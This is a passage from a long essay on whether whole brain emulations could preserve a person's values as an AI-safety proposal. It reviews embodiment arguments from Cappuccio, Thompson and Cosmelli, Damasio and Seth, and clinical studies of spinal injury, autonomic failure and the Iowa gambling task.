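The usual reply is that the brain's sensory areas are laid out in an orderly way. Neighbouring points on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, send signals through neighbouring points in a relay station deep in the brain to neighbouring points in the visual cortex. The centre of gaze takes up a disproportionately large area in everyone. Engineers could therefore work out roughly where each part of an image belonged without asking the emulated person, whose brain could then make the fine adjustments. Touch has similar maps, including the finger maps that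 survive amputation.

That reply is convincing for sight and touch but less so for hormones, which travel through the blood rather than along nerves and affect any neuron with suitable receptors. Engineers therefore need to know which receptors each neuron has, and electron microscope images reveal little about this. They might supply the correct amount of a stress hormone and still get the wrong response. Learning might not correct this error as it could correct misaligned vision, which makes a person miss the cup they reach for. A person who feels slightly too little disgust at cruelty may never encounter such clear evidence of a mistake.

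### The same person in the wrong state

The argument from states and traits is meant to show that someone could survive the loss of their body. States can be ignored for that purpose, since a person who wakes up irritable is still the same person. But the safety proposal depends on what the person does next. In the notation used earlier, behaviour depends on the whole brain state x(t), which includes fast-changing parts, such as fear or fatigue, as well as the slow-changing parts that hold traits, so even a perfect copy of someone's traits would only partly determine what they do.

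Most states of a living body end, because people eat, sleep and calm down. An emulated person might get no such relief if the body model lacked the signals that normally bring it. For example, an emulation of a patient and honest judge might have a body model that never registers that she has rested. She would remember her principles and still believe in them, and her friends would recognise her. But after a year of unbroken exhaustion, she might decide every case as the original would have done on her worst night. If her exhaustion counts as part of the situation, her value fidelity is good, because the original might have chosen the same way in that condition, but she would still be a poor person to trust with power.

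Discussions of safety can define emulation in a way that assumes this problem is solved. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls an emulated human aligned or mostly aligned, in a sense, despite the danger of someone so powerful and so cut off from humanity. But it defines an emulation as a program that behaves "truly as a human", even over long timescales. A program gradually deranged by a bad body model would presumably not qualify. The essay's conclusion therefore applies only to emulations with a good enough body, and leaves open how hard such a body would be to make.

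Defenders of replaceable bodies have a good answer to the case of the judge, which is that states are easier to repair than traits. Her makers might cure her exhaustion by correcting one signal in the body model, whereas nobody would know how to restore a sense of honesty that the scan had missed. But they would first have to recognise the fault, so the answer depends on premise 3, that other people can check the copy's values before giving it power. A doctor can diagnose thyroid failure with a blood test because results from millions of other people show what is normal. The first emulated people would have no such population for comparison, and so much about their lives would have changed at once that they might not know which change had caused a problem.

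## The view that mind and values need a living body

A better body model can supply an emulation's missing signals, but that is enough only if the body contributes nothing else. Some philosophers and neuroscientists think it contributes more, either because a mind belongs to one particular organism or because only a living thing can feel. Four such arguments bear on emulation. They support different conclusions, and some leave room for an artificial body, although people often treat them as a single position.

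### Cappuccio on which mind an upload would be

According to embodied mind theory, a mind cannot exist without a body, and the body is part of the mind. This conflicts with uploading. Cappuccio (2017) argues in *Mind-upload. The ultimate challenge to the embodied mind theory* that functionalism is not the source of the conflict, although philosophers usually blame it. Functionalism is the view that a belief or a pain is defined by its causes and effects, whatever material it occurs in. Cappuccio also treats whether a computer could be conscious as a secondary question.

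Cappuccio's own argument concerns identity. Uploading assumes that a mind can move from a brain to a computer and remain the same individual, even though only an abstract pattern is transferred. Embodied mind theory implies that a mind's identity depends on the details of its physical parts. If that is right, minds cannot move, and an upload is at best a new individual. Cappuccio ends by asking whether embodied mind theory can refute the assumption behind uploading, so he explains why the two views conflict but does not settle which is correct.

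The possibility of several copies is a separate reason to doubt that a pattern fixes a person's identity. Two computers running the same scan would start with the same pattern, but they could not both be the original person. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to live forever through emulation, but it matters much less for safety, because premise 1 requires only that the copy start with the original's values, which a new individual could also have.

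What emulated people believe about identity could still affect safety. A worker in Shulman's plan who accepted deletion because other copies would live on might withdraw consent if they came to believe embodied mind theory.

### Thompson and Cosmelli on the brain in a vat

Philosophers have long imagined a brain that stays alive in a vat while a computer stimulates its nerves. Many think such a brain could have exactly the experiences you are having now, which would mean that the body affects experience only by affecting the brain. Thompson and Cosmelli examine this idea by working out what the vat would have to do.

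A vat that kept a brain alive would have to supply blood, or something similar. Active neurons need extra blood immediately, and the brain generates much of its activity spontaneously, so an outside controller could not set the flow in advance. The pumps, the oxygen supply and the chemical recycling would have to respond to the brain from moment to moment, and the brain would have to help regulate them. The vat would also have to supply sensations. Signals to the optic nerve would need to change with every eye movement the brain commanded, without upsetting the chemical balance that kept the brain alive. Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that a vat capable of all this would be a substitute body.

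The thought experiment removes the body while the brain carries on as before. Thompson and Cosmelli argue that if we can do that only by providing another body, the experiment cannot show that the brain alone produces experience. They therefore propose, as a hypothesis for scientists to test, that the smallest system capable of consciousness is a whole self-sustaining organism.

Thompson and Cosmelli's case for the substitute body is much stronger than their case about consciousness. The brain might need a body only in the way that the scone in the earlier example needs an oven. They prefer to compare experience with digestion, since a stomach outside the body could go through all its usual motions and digest nothing. The two sides disagree about which comparison is right, so neither comparison can settle the matter.

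Some of the vat's problems disappear in software. An emulated brain needs no oxygen or nutrients, as Linssen and Lemmens (2016) point out in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*. The body model must still reproduce how changes in the blood affect neurons, but a mistake would not kill any tissue. Speed may also matter less. Thompson and Cosmelli cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought that calculating the right sensory signals would be too much for even the fastest computer. Unlike a living brain, an emulated one could be paused until the body model caught up, and the emulated person would notice nothing. This would not work in a robot, because events in the outside world would continue during the pause.

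The vat argument does imply that emulators must include a body model that responds to the brain. Most of the brain's inputs result from its own activity, as when someone gets frightened and then feels their heart pound. Recordings of the original person's bodily signals would be a poor substitute, because the emulated person would soon do something the original had not done, and the recordings would no longer match their behavior.

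Thompson and Cosmelli define a body by its organisation rather than its material. To count as a body, a system must sustain itself and control its own sensing and movement. They also think a brain in a vat would need physical sense organs and muscles, though these could be synthetic. By their definition, a self-sustaining robot would more plausibly count as a body than a simulation would.

### Damasio on feeling and value

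The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio traces feeling to homeostasis, the regulation that keeps an organism alive by holding conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within safe limits. In his theory, as *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* summarises it, feelings register the state of the body on a biological scale of values. They are pleasant when the organism's chances of survival and reproduction are improving and unpleasant when those chances are getting worse. *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious*, a review of Damasio's book, lists hunger, thirst, pain and tiredness among the earliest feelings to evolve. Fear, anger and joy came later and concern how the organism deals with its surroundings.

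*Probing for consciousness in machines* describes three levels in Damasio's theory, each building on the one before. At the lowest, the brain represents the state of the body. At the second, it represents an object together with the change that the object causes in the body, which produces a momentary sense of self. At the third, memory, language and planning extend this into a self with a past and a future. In this theory, even dreading a meeting next month depends on the brain's representation of the body.

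On this view, an emulated person with no body to regulate would have no basis for valuing anything. The argument is that an organism must regulate its body to survive, so some conditions are good for it and others are bad. Feelings register the difference and move the organism to act. Human values grew out of these feelings and still depend on them.

The weak point of this view is the claim that values still depend on bodily feelings. An adult's honesty might have grown out of childhood comfort and fear and yet persist without them, as the brain's map of the fingers persists after a hand is amputated. Researchers have used evidence from patients to test Damasio's related hypothesis that bodily signals guide decisions. The view that values need a living body is also more persuasive about hunger than about honesty. When people go on hunger strike, their need for food does not explain which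 cause they choose.

Damasio's *Descartes' Error* discusses the brain in a vat, in a passage that Thompson and Cosmelli quote. Damasio suspected that a brain with realistic bodily inputs might have "some mind", but he thought those inputs were unlikely to match the ones a real body produces when the brain is evaluating something. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro found this confused. He argued that the brain should work normally if the inputs match exactly, and that the thought experiment is incoherent if they cannot match.

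Shapiro's objection works against a thought experiment, but engineers would have to work with imperfectly matched inputs. If Damasio is right about where the mismatch would occur, a body model would be least accurate while the emulated person was weighing a choice. That is a more specific threat to premise 1 than the worry that some signal might be missing.

Damasio does not think that value requires a living body. According to *Artificial consciousness*, he and Kingson Man have proposed that machines with homeostatic processes could, under certain conditions, acquire a source of motivation and a way to evaluate their own behaviour, similar to feelings in living organisms.

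### Seth on prediction and life

Anil Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* defends a form of biological naturalism on which only living things can be conscious, though some may not be. His essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* gives a shorter, more recent version of the case. The positive part of his argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and correcting the predictions that turn out wrong.
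2. Its predictions about the inside of the body serve mainly to control the body, and people experience them as emotion and mood.
3. The work of staying alive goes on at every level, down to single cells that constantly rebuild themselves.
4. The processes behind consciousness are therefore probably inseparable from living matter.

In Seth's account, the brain can regulate quantities such as blood pressure by predicting the value the body needs and then acting to make the prediction come true. For example, blood pressure rises briefly when a person stands up, which prevents fainting. Emotions, on this account, feel good or bad, as the sight of a chair usually does not, because they concern how well this regulation is going.

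The third premise draws on research suggesting that some neurons fire partly to stop harmful by-products of their metabolism from building up, which makes their signalling hard to separate from their metabolism. Seth uses this finding against a thought experiment in which engineers replace a person's neurons with silicon chips, one at a time, without changing how the brain works. He also cites the philosopher Rosa Cao's example of nitric oxide, a chemical messenger that passes freely through cell membranes. A silicon brain would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places.

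An emulation could represent the by-products and the nitric oxide as extra variables, which would take some additional computing power. Seth answers that simulating a process does not make it happen, just as a simulated rainstorm does not make anything wet. Even a very detailed emulation would be conscious only if carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness, which Seth doubts.

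He also sees a contradiction in the hope of living on in an extremely detailed simulation. In his view, people want the extra detail because they suspect that something other than computation matters, yet they rely on computation to supply it. But a modeller might include a detail such as dopamine simply because it changes which neurons fire, and so changes the computation.

Seth admits that he has no conclusive argument and that biological naturalism is a minority view. Some of his critics reach the same conclusion for different reasons. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) doubts that minimising surprise can explain what animals do. A male funnel-web spider can spend decades in a den ambushing passing prey. Staying there would minimise surprise, but he must leave to mate. Godfrey-Smith holds that perception and prediction serve action, rather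 than the reverse.

Other replies question the link with life. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems, in which case a machine could have them without being alive. *Diverse Intelligence* objects more broadly that hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and surprising abilities in very simple systems, make it unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what conscious beings could be made of.

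### No body, a simulated body or a robot

The four arguments have different implications for a brain model with no body, one with a simulated body and one that controls a robot. The arguments do not cover every case explicitly, so several of these implications are inferred from them.

| Argument | No body | Simulated body | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied mind theory, as Cappuccio describes it | No mind | At most a new individual | At most a new individual |
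| Thompson and Cosmelli | No experience | Perhaps lifelike behaviour, but probably no experience | Experience possible if the robot sustains itself and controls its own movement |
| Damasio | No normal feelings or evaluations | More normal as the bodily signals improve | Something like feeling, if the robot regulates itself to survive |
| Seth | No consciousness | No consciousness, unless computation is enough for it | Probably none, because the robot does not rebuild its own material |

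All four positions count against a brain model with no body, though few supporters of emulation want such a model. The positions differ most on robots. A robot needs power and can break, so it has real needs of a kind. *Mind the matter* describes soft robots built from active, precarious parts, which resemble living tissue more closely than ordinary motors and grippers do.

Such a robot might be the best way to make a human emulation able to feel, but a poor way to preserve the original person's values. The copied brain has spent a lifetime regulating a human body. Engineers could make the emulated person feel hungry when the battery ran low, but a battery does not drain the way a stomach empties, and charging it is not much like eating. Signals that matched the robot's needs more closely would resemble those of the original body less.

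### Whether a simulated body has anything at stake

Functionalists reply to all arguments from life that metabolism contributes to a mind only through its effects, and that a sufficiently detailed body model can have the corresponding effects on a brain model. If low blood sugar makes a person irritable, a drop in simulated blood sugar can change the activity of the same neurons in the emulation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes one such position, organismic functionalism, which holds that consciousness requires functions such as self-maintenance, interoception and emotion. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) likewise treats biology as a guide to which kinds of information processing matter, and finds no fundamental conflict with the computational view.

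The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini has developed a version of functionalism that allows mental states to depend on functions that are not computations. Seth suggests continuous electromagnetic fields and the fine timing of signals as possible examples in the brain. Digestion is a clearer example from elsewhere in the body, since it requires real food. A digital computer can approximate such processes without carrying them out, so this version of functionalism offers less support for whole brain emulation.

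Piccinini also criticises uploading directly, arguing that it depends on three assumptions: that we can build realistic simulations of human brains, that these would have conscious minds like the originals, and that the original person would survive the process. He considers the first two implausible and the third false. The safety proposal needs only the first, and only requires the simulations to behave realistically.

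Those who hold that minds need a living body reply to functionalists that a simulated metabolism has nothing at stake. A person whose blood sugar falls to zero dies, but if the simulated value falls to zero, the computer keeps running and an operator can reset the value. *Making Sense of Sense Making* gives the underlying theory, which is that agents that generate and sustain themselves thereby bring about their own domains of meaning and value. By that standard, a simulated body has needs only because a programmer decided that it should.

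The makers could give an emulated person more to lose by making the program end, with no saved copy, if the simulated body failed. But it is hard to believe that deleting the backups would create feeling. A defender of the rejoinder could answer that the program still would not maintain itself, because its electricity and repairs would come from elsewhere. But patients in intensive care also depend on outside machines and people, and things still matter to them. The defender would have to say that the patients' cells still maintain themselves, which makes the argument depend on cells rather than on having something to lose.

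Stakes could affect behaviour more directly through the emulated person's beliefs. Linssen and Lemmens regard awareness of death as a central motive in human life. An emulated person who knew that a saved copy existed might become braver, or more reckless, than the original was. This could happen whether or not the emulated person felt anything.

### Feeling and conduct

Most of these arguments are about consciousness, while the safety proposal is mainly about how an emulation would behave. Seth also distinguishes consciousness from intelligence. Because intelligence is broadly a matter of doing things, he accepts that a sufficiently accurate simulation of it may be real intelligence, just as computers really do play chess. By the same reasoning, an emulation could keep the original person's promises even if it were not conscious.

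*Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness* (2026), a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, helps identify which versions of biological naturalism matter for safety. One version holds that life provides some broad ability that ordinary computers cannot match. If so, emulations would behave differently from people, which would undermine the safety proposal. But defenders of this version have to say what the ability is and show that consciousness requires it and that computers could not achieve it. Schwitzgebel doubts that this will be easy, because the leading scientific candidates, such as monitoring one's own mental states, seem like things a computer could do in principle.

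In the other version, a computer could do everything that a conscious animal does and still feel nothing. The safety proposal could still work if that were true. But Schwitzgebel points out that consciousness would then play no important psychological role, which many people will find hard to accept. Seth's case is mostly compatible with this version, although he also suggests that some forms of biological intelligence may never be adequately simulated.

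Eric Mandelbaum, another philosopher, thinks that a lack of feeling could change behaviour. In *Everything and More* he treats the need for a body as a small obstacle, because adding senses, movement and a few objects would be far easier than copying a brain. He worries more about the chemistry that a connectome leaves out, including hormones from the adrenal glands and sex organs that affect aggression and other behaviour. Since these hormones are made outside the brain, what he treats as a gap in the brain model is partly a gap in the body model.

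His argument about conduct starts from the claim that wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. If emulated people felt nothing, they might have no desires. They might have no beliefs either, because many theories hold that a state counts as a belief only if it combines with desires to produce action. In that case they would be like giant calculators, and nobody would know how to motivate them.

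This is a serious objection to copying only the connectome, but a weaker one to an emulation that reproduces the brain's causal workings, including its chemistry. When such an emulation's thirst circuits became active, it would reach for water, whether or not the cause counted as a desire. An emulation with no motivation would be easy to recognise because it would do nothing. That failure would be much safer than an emulated person who acts normally but cares slightly less about cruelty than the original person did.

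Still, if emulated people feel nothing, it is unclear in what sense they care about anyone, and that could weaken trust in them. People rely on a kind friend in new situations partly because they expect concern for others to guide what the friend does. A detailed emulation could offer similar grounds for trust if it had copied the mechanism behind that concern, whether or not it felt anything. A low-fidelity emulation might lack that mechanism.

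Whether emulations have feelings matters more directly to how people should treat them. If they are conscious, testing them could involve the grave wrongs that Bradley and Saad describe. If they are not, much of that objection disappears, and the testing that premise 3 calls for becomes easier to justify. Asking emulations whether they are conscious would not settle the question, because a faithful copy of someone who believed they were conscious would say that it was conscious even if Seth were right.

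## People whose brains have lost signals from the body

Damasio's theory of value suggests that kindness and honesty need continual support from bodily feelings. If so, people who lose some of those feelings should change in character. Several injuries and diseases allow a partial test, as does brain damage, including damage to the insula, a fold of cortex that represents the body's internal state. The results bear on premise 1, that a copy starts with the original's values, and premise 2, that it keeps them.

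| Condition | What the person loses | What usually remains |
|---|---|---|
| Complete spinal cord injury in the neck | Touch, pain and position sense from most of the body, and the brain's control of the sympathetic nerves, which speed up the heart and cause sweating | The vagus nerve, feeling in the face, and chemical signals in the blood |
| Pure autonomic failure | Automatic responses such as sweating and blood pressure control, along with the feedback from them | Touch, position sense and voluntary movement |
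| Peripheral neuropathy | Signals from damaged nerves, often those for touch and position | Signals from healthy nerves and the blood |
| Locked-in syndrome | Speech and almost all voluntary movement | Hearing, some eye movement, and often much bodily sensation |
| Damage to the frontal lobes or insula | Brain tissue that represents bodily signals or uses them | The signals themselves |

### Emotion after spinal cord injury

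In 1884 the psychologist William James proposed that an emotion is the perception of a change in the body. On this theory, someone who runs from a bear is afraid because they are running. A break in the spinal cord should therefore dull emotion, and a higher break should dull it more, because it disconnects more of the body. Injuries in the upper back or neck also disrupt the sympathetic nerves, according to *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution*.

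Hohmann (1966), who was paraplegic himself, interviewed 25 people with spinal injuries. They reported weaker anger, fear and sexual arousal than before, especially if their injuries were high on the spine, roughly as James would have predicted. One man with an injury near the top of the neck described getting "thinking mad, not shaking mad". But the patients also said they cried more easily at moving situations, which James's theory does not explain.

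Textbooks often cited these interviews, but the method was weak. Hohmann had proposed the hypothesis and also asked the questions himself. He asked for a particularly notable emotional experience from before the injury but only a comparable one from afterwards, which could have made the earlier emotions seem stronger.

In *Spinal cord lesions, peripheral feedback, and intensities of emotional feelings* (1991), Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues tried to correct these faults. Trained interviewers questioned 37 patients, on average five years after injury. Each patient tried to recall two frightening experiences, one from before the injury and one from after, that were similar in what happened and how much it mattered to them. They then did the same for anger. For each experience, the patients marked which statements applied. Some described the body, such as having shaky hands, and others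 described thoughts and urges, such as wanting to say something hurtful.

For the 23 patients who could recall two comparable frights, the average score for mental fear rose from 10.8 before injury to 13.1 after it, while the score for bodily fear stayed at 7.6. Among 32 patients, mental anger rose from 14.8 to 16.7, but this difference could be due to chance. Patients with injuries higher on the spine reported fewer bodily signs of fear, but no less fear in their thoughts and urges. All 37 patients also rated how their emotions had changed, on 20 scales. The average rating showed a change towards stronger emotion on 18 scales, and on 16 for the 14 patients with neck injuries.

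These results are strong evidence against the idea that spinal injury generally flattens emotion. They are weaker evidence that it heightens emotion, since a disabling injury gives people new reasons to be afraid or sad. The results also rely on patients' memories, which are unreliable. When the interviewers explained at the end that most theories give bodily feedback a role in emotion, about a fifth of the patients changed their minds about how the injury had affected their emotions.

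Later researchers disagree on how to read the existing studies. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, cite a 1988 study by Chwalisz and colleagues as evidence that spinal injury can weaken emotion. Nicotra, Critchley and colleagues (2006), in *Emotional and autonomic consequences of spinal cord injury*, list the same study among those that found no impairment, though they also cite it for the milder claim that perceiving bodily reactions can modify feelings. Deady, North and colleagues (2010), in *Examining the effect of spinal cord injury on emotional awareness*, note that the belief that spinal injury dampens emotion has persisted despite many studies that found no such effect.

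Nicotra and colleagues avoided the problem of memory by teaching people a new fear. Seven patients and seven healthy people lay in a brain scanner and looked at angry faces. One face came with a painful shock half of the time, to a part of the arm or shoulder where the person had normal feeling. Both groups could say which face came with the shock. In the healthy group, the heart slowed and blood vessels in the fingers narrowed when that face appeared, even without a shock. The patients as a group showed neither reaction. They also responded to the threat with more activity than the healthy group in some brain areas involved in pain, and less in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region above the eye sockets.

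So the patients knew which face was dangerous, but their bodies did not prepare for the shock. An emulated person with a crude body model might be in a similar position. The groups were small, though, and some of the injuries were incomplete. People also could not avoid the shock, so the task could not show whether lacking the reaction would have changed what they did.

Other studies also suggest a subtle change. *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) discusses an experiment by Pistoia and colleagues on people with complete spinal injuries, who recognised emotions in faces normally but had difficulty judging their own emotional response to frightening and angry scenes. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* (2025) cites a 2019 study in which spinal patients tended to work out what other people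 felt by reasoning rather than by simulating the emotion.

That last finding matters for value fidelity. Someone who reasons that a stranger is in pain may be just as willing to help as someone who winces at the sight. But an emulated person who reasoned where the original winced might act like the original in everyday situations and differently in unfamiliar ones, where the reasoning could go wrong or be easier to argue away.

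### Losing touch or movement

Losing the senses of touch and position can change how people relate to their own bodies. In *The Sense of the Body in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury*, Lenggenhager, Pazzaglia and colleagues (2012) gave 30 spinal patients and 16 healthy people a questionnaire on depersonalisation, the experience of feeling detached from oneself or unreal. The patients scored higher, reflecting greater detachment from their bodies. An emulated person with a poor sense of touch might well feel similarly detached. That would be unpleasant, but it is very different from being indifferent to other people.

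People with locked-in syndrome mainly lose movement. *Locked-in syndrome* (Hordila, García-Bravo and colleagues, 2024) describes how damage to the brainstem leaves them conscious but paralysed, often able to communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. The paralysis breaks most of the closed loop between movement and sensation. The syndrome is a poor test of interoception because organs and blood can still send signals to the brain.

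*Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a survey of 65 people with the syndrome, in which 72 percent said they were happy and 82 percent were satisfied with their personal relationships. But 40 percent were dissatisfied with their participation in society, 58 percent would not want resuscitation if their heart stopped, and 7 percent wished for euthanasia. The figures would leave out anyone too ill or too miserable to answer.

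Their wellbeing also seems to last. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, surveyed 39 patients in 2007 and again in 2013. Nearly three quarters reported a stable or better quality of life, and the degree of patients' physical disability in 2007 did not predict their quality of life in 2013. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, note that patients rate their lives more positively than carers and relatives assume. Something similar may hold for severe spinal injuries, since Weckwerth, Gaschler and colleagues (2025) titled their study of patients on ventilators *Feeling Trapped and Optimistic*.

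This is some evidence that an emulated person with a crude virtual body would not soon break down mentally. It supports premise 2 only indirectly, because the surveys measured happiness rather than character, and a person can become more selfish while remaining happy.

### The somatic marker hypothesis

After studying people with frontal lobe damage, Damasio developed a more precise theory of how bodily signals affect choices. One patient, EVR, lost much of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex because of a brain tumour. He scored normally or better on tests of memory, attention and reasoning, and he still knew how people ought to behave. But he could no longer plan ahead or make ordinary personal decisions, and he chose unsuitable friends and business partners. He and similar patients also reacted weakly to emotional pictures and events.

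Damasio proposed that these patients had lost the use of somatic markers, which are bodily reactions that the brain has learned to associate with particular options. Suppose someone loses money in a deal with a charming stranger and feels sick. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex links the sick feeling to that kind of deal. When a similar offer comes along, part of the feeling returns, consciously or not, and the person turns away from the offer before weighing its pros and cons.

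The reaction can reach the brain in two ways. In the body loop, the stomach tightens and the brain senses it. In the "as-if" loop, the brain predicts the tightening and responds to the prediction, which is faster. The as-if loop lies entirely within the brain, so a good scan would copy it, whereas the body loop would work only as well as the emulation's body model.

### The Iowa gambling task

Damasio's laboratory at the University of Iowa tested the hypothesis with a card game. The player receives $2,000 in pretend money and sees four decks that look the same. The experimenter explains that some decks are worse than others, but doesn't say which, or how long the game will last. Every card wins money, and some also carry a penalty. The game stops after 100 cards.

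| Deck | Winnings from ten cards | Penalties in ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,250, spread over five cards | –$250 |
| B | $1,000 | $1,250, on one card | –$250 |
| C | $500 | $250, spread over five cards | +$250 |
| D | $500 | $250, on one card | +$250 |

To do well, the player must give up the larger wins of decks A and B. In the first experiment, 44 healthy people gradually learned to do this, while six patients with damage that included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex kept preferring the bad decks. In a second experiment, the researchers measured small changes in sweating through the skin's electrical conductance. Both groups sweated after wins and losses. After a while, healthy players also began to sweat before choosing, and more so before choosing a bad deck, but the patients never did.

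The Iowa group also tried a reversed version of the game, in which the good decks had large immediate penalties and even larger rewards later. The patients did badly again. They seemed to neglect both later rewards and later penalties, since greed or indifference to losses alone would not explain both results.

In another version, the experimenters stopped the game every ten cards to ask players what they thought was going on. Healthy players began to sweat ahead of risky choices, and to choose better, before they could explain why. About 30 percent of them never reached a clear explanation but played normally anyway. Three of the six patients worked out which decks were bad but still chose badly.

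A patient who knows the right choice but doesn't make it is similar to an emulated person who remembers the original's principles but no longer acts on them, which is the most worrying outcome for the safety proposal. If a missing bodily signal could cause that condition, premise 1 would depend heavily on the body model.

### What the players know

Maia and McClelland challenged the claim that bodily signals come before knowledge. According to Dunn and colleagues, Maia and McClelland asked 20 healthy players detailed questions after every 20 cards, instead of the Iowa group's broad ones. Players who were choosing well could nearly always give a reasonably accurate account of the decks, and players knew which decks were good more reliably than they chose them. Another 20 players, who answered only the original questions, performed just as well, so the detailed questions probably hadn't helped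 players work out which decks were good. If players already know that a deck is bad, their sweating may result from that knowledge and play no part in their choice.

Bechara and colleagues (2005) replied for the Iowa group that the hypothesis never required the signals to be unconscious. They also pointed to the patients who understood the game and still lost, which knowledge alone cannot explain. Maia and McClelland suggested that players who pick a deck they believe to be bad may be testing that belief. This is plausible for a healthy player early in the game, but less so for a patient who is still losing at the end.

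Other experiments make it doubtful that the sweating guides the choice. Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the good decks had the larger wins and penalties. Players now sweated more before choosing the *good* decks but still chose them, which suggests that they were reacting to the size of the stakes. Damasio and colleagues replied that a somatic marker can flag a good option as well as a bad one, which may be true but makes the hypothesis harder to test. In a study of 96 students by Crone and colleagues, only the best third of players showed different bodily reactions before good and bad choices, though the middle third also learned to choose well.

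Someone can accept that emotion helps people decide and still reject the somatic marker hypothesis, which is one account of how it does so. Linquist and Bartol, in *Two Myths about Somatic Markers*, describe the hypothesis as a proposed mechanism, separate from the evidence from patients with frontal damage that emotion plays a role in decisions.

### Gambling without the signals

People who have lost bodily signals but have healthy frontal lobes provide a more direct test. In *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage*, North and O'Carroll (2001) gave the Iowa task to people with complete spinal cord injuries in the lower neck and to matched healthy people. The two groups did not differ significantly in the cards they chose or the money they ended up with.

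Pure autonomic failure removes different signals. Coon (2025), in *Pure Autonomic Failure*, describes people whose blood pressure drops when they stand and who may sweat less than normal. Heims and colleagues (2004), in *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback of autonomic responses*, tested patients who had developed the disease in middle age. They were as good as healthy people at recognising emotional expressions, inferring what others were thinking and understanding social situations. They did worse only at attributing emotions to people, a result the researchers thought needed confirming. Dunn and colleagues report that the six patients did better than the comparison group on the Iowa task. With so few patients that advantage may be luck, but it would be unlikely if they had a serious deficit.

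Two results weakly suggest the opposite. The Iowa group found that 20 people with peripheral neuropathy were mildly impaired at the task, though as of 2006 it had published this only in conference abstracts. In another study, epilepsy patients with implants that stimulate the vagus nerve did the task twice. They moved from the bad decks to the good ones when the stimulation was secretly switched on, and from the good decks to the bad ones when it was off. Overall they did no better with stimulation than without it, so this is at most a hint that the vagus nerve affects such choices.

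In a 2025 review, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls calls the evidence against an important role for bodily responses in emotion "rather overwhelming". That seems too strong, given how many signals the patients kept. Defenders of somatic markers can say that the remaining signals were enough, or that the as-if loop took over. Dunn and colleagues complain that these replies make the hypothesis almost impossible to disprove, because no patient has lost both every bodily signal and the as-if loop.

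Which reply is right matters a lot for emulation. If the as-if loop replaced the lost signals, the copied brain would include that loop, which would protect it against a poor body model. Some of Bermond and colleagues' patients felt emotions in parts of the body that had no sensation, which fits this idea. But if the vagus nerve and hormones preserved the patients' emotions, as North and O'Carroll suggest they might have, an emulated person would need good models of both.

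### Damage to the brain's map of the body

The Iowa group tested 45 people with various kinds of frontal damage and 35 with damage near the side or back of the brain. Only those with damage to regions in Damasio's proposed network did badly on the task. The network includes the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the amygdala, the insula and the areas that handle touch. *Towards an Integrative Framework of Self-Regulation* (2026), a review of 16 studies of emotion and decision-making in clinical groups, reports poor performance on the task in Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease and frontotemporal dementia.

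All of these are disorders of the brain. They show that good judgement needs certain brain tissue, some of which represents the body, though people sometimes cite them as evidence that it needs a body. A faithful emulation would include that tissue, so the frontal patients are mainly a reason to worry about the quality of the scan. If the scan blurred the insula or the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, even a perfect body model might not help, because the emulated brain could not use the signals properly.

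The two kinds of damage may not stay separate, however. Critchley and colleagues scanned 15 people with pure autonomic failure and found less grey matter than normal in the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, another region involved in regulating the body. Dunn and colleagues suggest that these regions may have shrunk because they no longer received their usual input. If so, an emulated person could start with a perfect copy of the insula and gradually lose some of its function, which would threaten premise 2. But Coon describes the disease as a build-up of a protein in the brain, so the disease might have caused the shrinkage directly. Makers of an emulation could check for such changes more easily than doctors can, by comparing the running model with the original scan.

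### Moral judgement and lasting values

Damasio's group called the changes in patients like EVR "acquired sociopathy". *Response to Hypothetical Social Scenarios in Individuals with Traumatic Brain Injury* describes people with ventromedial frontal damage who did not feel embarrassed when most people would. The somatic marker explanation is that selfish acts bring immediate benefits, and without a bodily warning nothing counts strongly enough against them. *Social Cognition Deficits* links poor moral judgement after brain injury to difficulty processing guilt and shame.

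Studies of spinal injury and autonomic failure have found nothing like this. Patients may find that anger no longer makes them shake, or have trouble saying how strongly a scene affects them, but there is no sign that they become ruthless. Losing the signals affects how some emotional states feel, while the serious changes in character traits follow brain damage. This is moderately good evidence for premise 1, since it suggests that an adult's values do not depend on any one of these signals.

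The evidence is only moderate because researchers have mostly measured other things. Bermond and colleagues asked how intense emotions were, and Heims and colleagues gave tests of social understanding, which EVR might have passed too. To measure value fidelity, researchers would need to know how generous or truthful people were before they lost the signals, and compare that with how they behaved afterwards when honesty was against their interests. Disability complicates this comparison, because someone who needs help to leave the house has fewer opportunities to cheat or take risks, and more reason to stay on good terms with other people.

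Diseases that affect both movement and the brain are weak evidence on whether minds need bodies. *Unraveling Moral Reasoning in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* compares healthy people with people who have ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Those with ALS were less willing to endorse harming one person to save several. But ALS can also damage brain areas involved in thought and emotion, so the difference may have nothing to do with the body.

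### Signals that no patient has lost

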